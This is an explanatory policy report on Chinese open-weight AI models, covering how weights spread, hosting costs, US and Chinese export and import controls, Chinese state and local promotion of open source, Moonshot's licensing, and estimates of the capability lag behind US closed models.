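# Chinese open-weight AI models: state promotion, export controls and import restrictions

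## What are open-weight models, and what can governments control?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI release some of the world's most capable models this way. The leading US companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. The National Law Review calls this the one undisputed difference between the two countries' models.

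The US and Chinese governments have both started to regulate parts of this business. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). In November 2026, the department extended its controls to rented computing power under what this report calls the remote access rule. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry had proposed requiring licenses to export the country's most advanced AI technology, in Announcement No. 48. The US is also debating whether to restrict Chinese models domestically. How much these measures can achieve depends on what a model physically is and who holds a copy.

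### From training run to file

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one node in the model's network influences another. In policy writing, "parameters" and "weights" mean much the same thing.

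Training sets these numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, the developer then refines the model on selected examples and rewards good answers. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

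Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model. China's draft uses it as one of several thresholds for deciding which models are advanced enough to control.

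Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means feeding new text through the same numbers. So several hundred million dollars of work produces a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model without repeating the work.

### Downloading a model and renting it

A developer can sell the use of a model without handing over its weights, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. Moonshot AI both sells API access to Kimi K3, its largest model, and releases the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model in July 2026 with immediate API access, at $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output, and promised the full weights within two weeks.

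An API customer depends on the developer for every answer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A government with authority over the developer can order any of these steps. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter suspending foreign access to two of the company's newest models.

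None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. The file is stored on the user's disk, and the program that runs it does not need to contact the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access. The user can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users do not have to install it.

The developer also cannot recall the file after releasing it. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a listing. Bengio and colleagues consider that a real barrier to casual users, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Some releases don't depend on such a site. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites the French company Mistral, which published its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces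 of a file directly to one another. Copies can multiply quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month from Hugging Face alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one, which leaves it only the option of withholding later models.

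People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer gives away. Open-source software normally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, under a licence with few conditions. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data and code, and some attach conditions to the weights. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Kimi K3 on its own servers, lists the model's training data as undisclosed, so someone with the weights can run and alter Kimi K3 but could not retrain it from scratch.

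### The cost of running a large model

Using a model can cost money even when downloading it is free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that uses about four bits (half a byte) each, so the model takes up at least 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes.

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of that in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that its parameters are divided into groups and it uses only some of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 groups, of which the model uses 16, so it uses only 104 billion parameters per token. That saves arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different groups.

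vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the makers of widely used software for running models, estimates the requirement at 1,680 gigabytes. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128, so the model needs two such servers. On newer hardware, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model "can barely fit" in one eight-chip B300 machine. Those are minimums. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, for efficiency when serving many users.

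Hyperstack, which rents out such hardware and so has a commercial interest, describes running Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Excluding input charges, $64 would buy about 4.3 million output tokens through Moonshot's API. A single user on the fastest set-up that vLLM tested, which had newer chips, would use about 1.3 million tokens in an hour. Running a private copy of a model this size therefore makes sense only for an organisation that can keep the machines busy or has another reason to keep its data away from Moonshot.

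Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, and a compressed version takes up about 19 gibibytes. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) ran it on one desktop machine. Governments would find the Qwen model harder to restrict than Kimi K3, because thousands of people can run it unnoticed at home, while most people who want Kimi K3 will have to go through a company with a data centre.

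### Spread and capability

Policies on open-weight models have two goals that are easy to confuse. One is to limit spread, which is how many people and organisations can obtain and run a model, and where. The other is to limit capability, which is how good a model a company or country can build.

If Beijing refused Moonshot permission to publish the weights of its next model abroad, foreign users could not download it, so the model would spread less. It would be just as capable, and Chinese companies would still have it. Moonshot could probably also keep selling foreigners access through its API, since China's draft controls exclude APIs, websites and apps, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. A US restriction on chips, by contrast, may weaken or delay Moonshot's next model, but it does not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that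 people have already downloaded.

### Where governments can act

Governments have a different way to control a model at each stage between the chip factory and the user.

| Stage | What it requires | Government lever | What the lever mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced processors, bought or rented | Chip export controls; rules on cloud rental | Capability |
| Training data | Text, and sometimes the outputs of stronger models | Action against distillation | Capability |
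| Training | Computing power, money, engineers | Chip and cloud controls; state funding | Capability |
| Release | A decision to upload the weights | Export licences for models; state encouragement to publish | Spread |
| Hosting | Data centres with enough memory | Import restrictions; chip and cloud controls | Spread |
| Use | A download or an account | Restrictions on use | Spread |

Governments control chips mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on what may leave a country or reach particular foreign buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. These controls still apply when a foreign owner sends an item on to another country.

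Most export controls require the seller to get a licence from the government before it ships. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For instance, under a US rule that the Federal Register (2026) published in January, sellers of certain chips may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of the same product that they ship to US customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. China has a similar system for technology. Its export catalogue, according to China Daily, divides controlled technologies into "restricted" ones, which need a licence, and "prohibited" ones, which may not be exported.

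Some licence requirements depend on the buyer. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations and people that it regards as a national security concern. Sending a listed organisation the items named in its entry requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Under BIS's regulation on the list, a committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The list restricts what an organisation may receive, so it does not by itself stop an American from downloading a model that a listed Chinese company has published.

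A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them by sending its data to someone else's data centre and getting back the results. For years BIS told cloud companies that its rules did not cover this service because, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the provider ships nothing to the customer. A chip control with that gap limits where Chinese companies train their models more than whether they can train them. The remote access rule is an attempt to close the gap.

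Besides using more chips, developers can improve a model through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek used the worked-out reasoning of its R1 model to refine another of its models, V3, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding V3's pre-training. A developer can also distill a competitor's closed model without access to its weights, using only an account and a great many of the model's answers. The competitor can close suspicious accounts, and its government can help through intellectual property law or penalties on the companies responsible. Developers still need chips for distillation, because the student must already be a capable model before it can learn much from the teacher.

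During training, a foreign government can control little except the supply of computing power. The developer's own government can do more, and it can support development rather than restrict it. State promotion covers subsidies for computing power and research, as well as official encouragement to publish the results, so it can make models both more capable and more widely distributed.

Nobody can stop a model's weights from spreading once they are released, so an export licence for a model has to take effect before the upload. US export rules also generally stop applying once software or technology is "published", which under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* includes posting it on a public website without limits on further distribution. There are narrow exceptions, such as certain encryption software and files for making guns.

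After release, control shifts to the country where people run the model. NVIDIA has offered Kimi K3 from its own servers since August 2026, and CoreWeave, a US cloud company, lets customers upload the weights and pay by the hour for the chips. Washington can regulate both US businesses even though it has no control over Moonshot, the model's developer. One legal basis would be the Commerce Department's ICTS authority to prohibit or restrict transactions in information and communications technology that have links to foreign adversaries. An import restriction under this authority could remove a very large model from most of the US market, because few organisations can run one without help.

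Restrictions on use are the hardest to enforce. A government can ban its own agencies and contractors from using a model and can check that they comply. It can extend the ban to everyone else, but no central record shows who is running a downloaded model. If the model fits on a desktop computer, an inspector would have to find that computer.

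## Why do Chinese companies publish their models, and what does the state do to encourage it?

Chinese developers publish their models mainly for commercial reasons. Publishing brings them users who would otherwise never have tried their models, and other companies can serve some of those users on their own computers. The Chinese government has endorsed the practice in national plans since 2025. Local governments add subsidies, but the largest pay for computing power and AI use in general, and the grants for open-source work are small.

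### What a company gains by publishing

Moonshot AI, which started in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed. *Kimi's tightrope*, an Interconnected article on the company's business model, says the response was so poor that Moonshot began publishing the weights of later versions. Hardly anyone in the US had heard of the company until programmers there found those versions effective and cheap for coding. In July 2026, Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times.

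Publishing a model helps an unknown company because customers can test it themselves, study its design and adapt it to a particular job. A business that would never send confidential documents to a server in China can run the model on its own machines. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, credits this openness with winning trust for companies that were close behind the frontier. These companies gained users and name recognition around the world but gave up revenue.

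Chinese companies also had little competition. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in July 2026 that there were no cheap, open American alternatives (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina collection of expert comments).

Publishing may also help with hiring, because engineers can point to a model that thousands of people have tried, when at a closed company they could show outsiders little of what they had built. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and academics' achievements, which should make such work more attractive to people starting a career. It is hard to tell how much any of this affects where engineers choose to work.

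A company may also hope that its model becomes a standard. Once programmers have written tools for one family of models, they can adopt the next version with little extra work. The page where Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's weights has instructions for running the model with vLLM, SGLang and Docker, all made by other organisations. But the instructions use the format of OpenAI's API for requests. Because Moonshot has followed an American company's standard, customers can easily switch to Kimi or away from it.

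### Using other companies' chips

US export controls make AI chips scarce for Chinese companies, so a popular model can attract more users than its developer can serve. If the weights are public, a cloud company can run the model on its own chips for some of those users, which leaves the developer with more chips for training.

Moonshot has been short of capacity. After it released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, it had less and less room for customers who wanted to process more tokens per minute, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars or guarantee payment in advance in return for priority. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new sign-ups, according to Interconnected.

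Hosts such as NVIDIA have supplied some of the missing hardware. Few users can afford to run K3 themselves, so most of the help has to come from such hosts.

Even so, a shortage of chips is probably not why Moonshot began publishing its models. If Interconnected is right that the company opened them because too few people wanted the closed one, it was short of users at the time. The K3 launch also fits the explanation badly, because Moonshot had more customers than it could handle, yet nobody else could host the model for the first 11 days. Moonshot started selling access on 16 July but held back the weights until 27 July, a schedule that Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on the first day.

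A company can also use other people's hardware without publishing anything. Anthropic, for example, sells its closed Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. But this requires a cloud company willing to negotiate, and a little-known start-up may not find one. Open weights let hosts start running a model without asking its developer, which probably helped Moonshot more when it was obscure than it does now.

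Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud business and has far more computing power to sell, has experimented with offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on that cloud. This is consistent with the idea that scarce hardware pushes companies towards openness. But Alibaba also has a simpler reason to keep its best model closed, which is that anyone who wants to use it has to become a cloud customer.

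### How publishers make money

Chinese developers have earned money from their open models mainly by running them for customers through their own APIs. CnTechPost puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (a year's income projected from the current rate) above $100 million in early March 2026. Publishing a model exposes this business to competition because customers can rent the same model from another host. Under the terms of Moonshot's earlier models, that host owed Moonshot nothing.

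Moonshot has tightened those terms. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive open-source licence, with one added condition. A company with a very large product based on K2 had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Moonshot kept that condition for K3, where it applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It also added a financial condition.

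The new condition covers what the licence calls "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders use the model, usually through an API, with meaningful control over what goes into it. A company that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The limit counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue from unrelated products. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

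Most other users still pay nothing. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement. A software company can also build K3 into a particular feature of its product without one, provided its customers do not get general access to the model. If the product is big enough, it must display the model's name. Companies that only pass requests on to another host do not need an agreement either.

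Moonshot wants a share of the revenue that large cloud hosts earn from its Kimi K3 model. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, relaying a Reuters report, describes early talks in which Moonshot sought as much as 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The companies had not reached an agreement at that point. If a host charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would earn $4.50 from a 30% share without using any of its own chips. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced a revenue-sharing deal in July but did not disclose the terms, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*.

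Moonshot has no technical means of stopping a host from ignoring the licence, so it has to rely on large companies not wanting to be sued. A signed contract is also a risk for Moonshot, because it gives the US government a transaction to block. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for tighter US policy, adds that a cloud provider's customers might never see the terms of the provider's deal with Moonshot.

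Moonshot's K3 licence is not fully open, but it is more open than Alibaba's experiment with offering a Qwen model only through the cloud. Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, expects the pressure to close models to grow, because larger models cost more to train and so their developers need more revenue.

### What national documents promise

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the most detailed national statement on open-source AI as part of a policy usually called the AI Plus opinions. "Opinions" here are instructions to ministries and local governments. The council instructed them to support communities in which developers share models, tools and datasets, to create incentives for contributors, and to develop projects with international influence.

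China's State Council attached no budget or numerical target to that point, though it set targets elsewhere in the opinions. For instance, it wants more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. It also promised more government funding for AI as a whole, without giving an amount.

The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 adds little. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government commits in one sentence to strengthening the open-source ecosystem and improving how it operates. A list of AI projects includes faster development of open-source technology for the world. Both passages are statements of approval. The planners also want to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies, which could help developers whether or not they publish their models.

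*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, finds the five-year plan's tone on AI surprisingly subdued, given how much of the world market Chinese companies had won with low prices and open models. But Premier Li Qiang stressed the importance of open-source AI in his annual work report that month, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

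Ministries have been similarly vague about open source. Their policy on AI in manufacturing, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a target of selecting 1,000 companies as examples for others, but for open source it sets only the general aim of a "globally leading" ecosystem.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about open source to foreign audiences. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which came out of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, urges countries to build open-source communities across borders and to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", but it includes no funding or targets. At the same conference a year later, President Xi called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and in his next point insisted that AI stay "secure and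 controllable" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). His specific commitments were on other matters, such as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

That same day, China's planning agency and other departments issued a plan that encourages countries to build open-source communities together, as China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, promised that China would provide the world with powerful open-source models. Those models would largely come from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which build the leading ones.

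### What local governments pay for

Cities and districts do spend money, and the largest sums are for using AI. Shanghai's 2025 measures to expand AI use (*上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*), from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, offered vouchers worth a total of one billion yuan, or roughly $140 million. The city can refund up to 30% of the rent a company pays for computing power, and extra money from the company's district can raise the refund to as much as 100% for up to a year.

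None of this requires a company to publish its models. The city's next call for applications, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), lists API fees among the costs that the vouchers cover, and customers can pay API fees for closed models as well as open ones. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a high-tech zone in the capital, has a comparable scheme, which it explains to applicants in its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*.

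Some vouchers also promote Chinese chips. In eastern China, the Wenzhou Municipal Government's policy package *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措* (2025) subsidizes buyers of domestic computing power at three times the rate for other buyers.

A few programmes support open source specifically. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, offers open-source developers grants and free computing power, and wants government bodies and state-owned companies to lead in using open-source technology, according to *Hangzhou urges to build 'AI Open-source Capital'* (2025). Guangzhou's Tianhe District pays companies that build open-source platforms, under the district government's *2025年天河区推进开源技术发展、打造公共智能算力中心支持申报指南*. The city of Beijing will reward the first successful commercial uses of open-source products in important industries, Yang reported for the Xinhua news agency in *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*.

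The most detailed plan is the Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025). It sets targets and encourages the city's state-owned companies to consider open-source contributions when they promote staff. Under the plan, regulators are to reduce or waive penalties for minor legal violations by open-source AI platforms and projects. That leniency could be worth more than a small grant to a developer worried about copyright or content rules.

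| Local programme | Type of support | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, AI measures | Money for AI in general | Vouchers: 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for models, 100 million for training data |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, model vouchers | Money for AI in general | 100 million yuan a year; up to half of a user's contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan |
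| Wenzhou Municipal Government, computing vouchers | Money for AI in general | 30% of the cost of domestic computing power, 10% of other computing power; limit of 500,000 yuan a year |
| Hangzhou package, in *Hangzhou urges to build 'AI Open-source Capital'* | Money for open source | Up to 1 million yuan per project, plus free computing power |
| Tianhe District government, platform grants | Money for open source | One payment of up to 2 million yuan per recognised platform |
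| Beijing plan for 2026–2028, reported by Yang | Targets and money for open source | 10 internationally influential projects and 30 leading domestic ones; reward set as a share of the purchase price |
| Shanghai Municipal Government, open-source plan | Targets, with vouchers but no stated budget | By 2027: one or two internationally influential communities, 100 companies, more than 200 projects and 3 million developers |

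The grants are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model. Hangzhou's maximum of 1 million yuan (about $140,000) would pay for about three months' rental of the 32-chip set-up that Hyperstack describes for Kimi K3. A grant of that size may keep a small software project going, but it could hardly persuade Moonshot or Alibaba to give away a flagship model.

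### State strategy or commercial choice?

Some analysts see Chinese openness as part of a national strategy. Schaefer argues in DigiChina that the popularity of these models gives Beijing a once-in-a-generation opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), she expects Beijing to press this advantage for as long as it can. DigiChina describes Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on the day before Xi's speech as "seemingly coordinated", but the timing is weak evidence of coordination because any AI company might choose to launch a product just before a major AI conference.

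Companies seem to have moved before the state did. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, set up the model-sharing site ModelScope in November 2022, nearly three years before the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions. Moonshot released Kimi K2 a month before the opinions. By April 2026, ModelScope had more than 25 million users and had given away over 100 million hours of computing time, according to its own report, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The national-level communities that the industry ministry promotes had about 11 million users, according to China Electronics News (2026).

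Official support for open source began before 2025, however. The Tianhe grants, for example, rest on a policy from 2024, so the government's interest in open-source AI did not simply follow companies' success with it. But the grants fund platforms where people share and test software, and do not reward developers for publishing frontier models.

Openness looks like a commercial choice that the state later endorsed and now hopes to benefit from. Moonshot switched to open models after its closed model failed to attract users. If openness were mainly a state project, companies that keep models closed would probably face pressure to release them, but the national plans' provisions on open source do not require anyone to publish, and Alibaba was able to reserve its best Qwen model for its own cloud.

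The endorsement still matters, because a Chinese company could not keep publishing frontier models against the government's wishes. Companies can take public support from Xi and the State Council as a sign that publishing is politically safe for now. That support has never been unconditional, as the word "non-sensitive" in the 2025 action plan suggests, and the export controls proposed in October 2026 would give officials a way to refuse permission to publish. Companies may also stop publishing without instruction from Beijing. If Moonshot obtains enough chips, or enough paying cloud partners, to reach its customers without public weights, it will have much less reason to publish its next model.

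## How capable and how widely used are Chinese open-weight models?

The best Chinese open-weight models are several months behind the best closed US models. Most broad estimates from 2026 put the gap between four and eight months, although one popular index put some of the models less than three months behind. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of tests. Use is harder to measure than capability because nobody can track what people do with a model after they download it.

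### The leading models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these models. The company began selling API access to it on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for Kimi K3.

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* explains that Moonshot trained K3 further with a large round of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Moonshot also redesigned some of the model's layers so that long documents take less computing power. It removed cybersecurity data from the training to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems on an internal cybersecurity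 test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

When Moonshot released K3's weights in July, it also published a technical report and three pieces of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

DeepSeek released V4 Pro and a smaller model, V4 Flash, in April 2026 and has updated both since. Z.ai has replaced its main GLM model several times this year, from GLM-5 in February to GLM-5.3 by October. Alibaba's Qwen family ranges from desktop-sized models to a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, which the company previewed in July, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The sizes of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in the table come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

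| Developer | Model | Parameters | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | API 16 July 2026, weights 27 July |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | API 23 October 2026, weights 4 November |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 24 April 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | By July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | By August 2026 |

### How to measure a lag in months

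A capability lag is the time between a closed frontier model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Analysts measure it by finding the closed model that the open-weight model equals and counting the months between their releases. They usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Exact matches are rare because companies release new models only every few weeks or months, so the estimated lag depends on which model is used for comparison. K2.6 is about eight months behind if GPT-5 counts as its equal, and five if Gemini 3 Pro does.

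Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method because it does not depend on which neighbouring model is picked for comparison. But a trend line can hide a sudden jump.

All of these methods use past data. Estimating how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best US model requires a forecast. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 put it about five months behind on Epoch's index. But scaling01 expected Chinese models to take until March 2027 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on the same index, which would be a lag of 11 months.

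### The main estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners have to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave it an ability score for each model.

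V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a seventh of its much less certain estimate for GPT-5. DeepSeek thus seems to have reached GPT-5's level with far less training compute than OpenAI used.

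Epoch AI itself estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it matched the best open-weight model available with the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. This rule is lenient towards open models, because one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many random resamples of the test results. The lag grows to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher. Epoch included open-weight models from every country, but Chinese ones such as K2.6 were among the best.

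Epoch AI has also published a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, listed under October 2026 in its *Open-weight models*. This figure covers only cybersecurity skills, so it does not show that the general lag has grown since May.

Some smaller studies use simpler methods. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches each open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a personal judgement based on test results and early users' reactions.

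| Source | What it measured | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and hidden benchmarks | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in general | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in general | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
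| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | Personal judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

### Public and hidden tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind by CAISI's method and about two by yaroslavvb's. CAISI's results for individual tests show how the two estimates can differ. On six widely used tests of mathematics, science and software engineering, V4 Pro was at most 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the two tests that CAISI describes as held out, with tasks that developers could not have trained on, it was 33 and 34 points behind. On CAISI's cybersecurity test, it was 39 points behind.

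One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models to do well on public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger lag on private benchmarks, which fits this explanation. But the public tests are also easier, which could hide part of the gap. GPT-5.5 got every question right on one of the mathematics tests, so a better model could not have scored higher. CAISI's results do not separate these two explanations, and both could be true.

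The size of the gap also depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI weighted five subjects equally but tested V4 Pro on only one benchmark in each of two subjects, so about half of the weight fell on the three tests where V4 Pro did worst. The gap would have been much smaller if mathematics had carried most of the weight.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek had at least as much reason to choose flattering tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro roughly matched US models that were only about two months old.

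Moonshot's launch figures for K3 have a similar weakness. According to scaling01, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent, and few tested serious mathematics. Moonshot said that K3's overall performance trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The same model with a different score

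Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026 that K3 scored 57 on its Intelligence Index, level with models such as Opus 4.8. Its *Kimi K3 (Max)* now gives the score as 44. The score is lower because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

The largest revision came on 28 October. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that, for the first time, 60% of the new index rests on private questions or hidden answers. One new test has 132 programming tasks from open-source projects. To pass, a model must write code good enough for the project's maintainers to accept, whereas older tests checked only whether the code worked.

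K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index, 12 points behind the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5. On the previous version, the best open model had been only 3 points behind the leader. The biggest differences are in science. On a set of very hard expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But K3.1 Pro scored 67% on a test of command-line tasks, the highest of any model. An October version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash also beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the new programming test.

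These scores cannot be converted directly into months of progress, because a 12-point gap could represent two months or ten, depending on how older models would score on the new tests. A fixed version of the index still puts current models on the same scale, which is why Sebastian Raschka includes scores from version 5.0 in his illustrated gallery of model designs. To track progress over time, Artificial Analysis has started a separate index that covers the main language models since November 2022.

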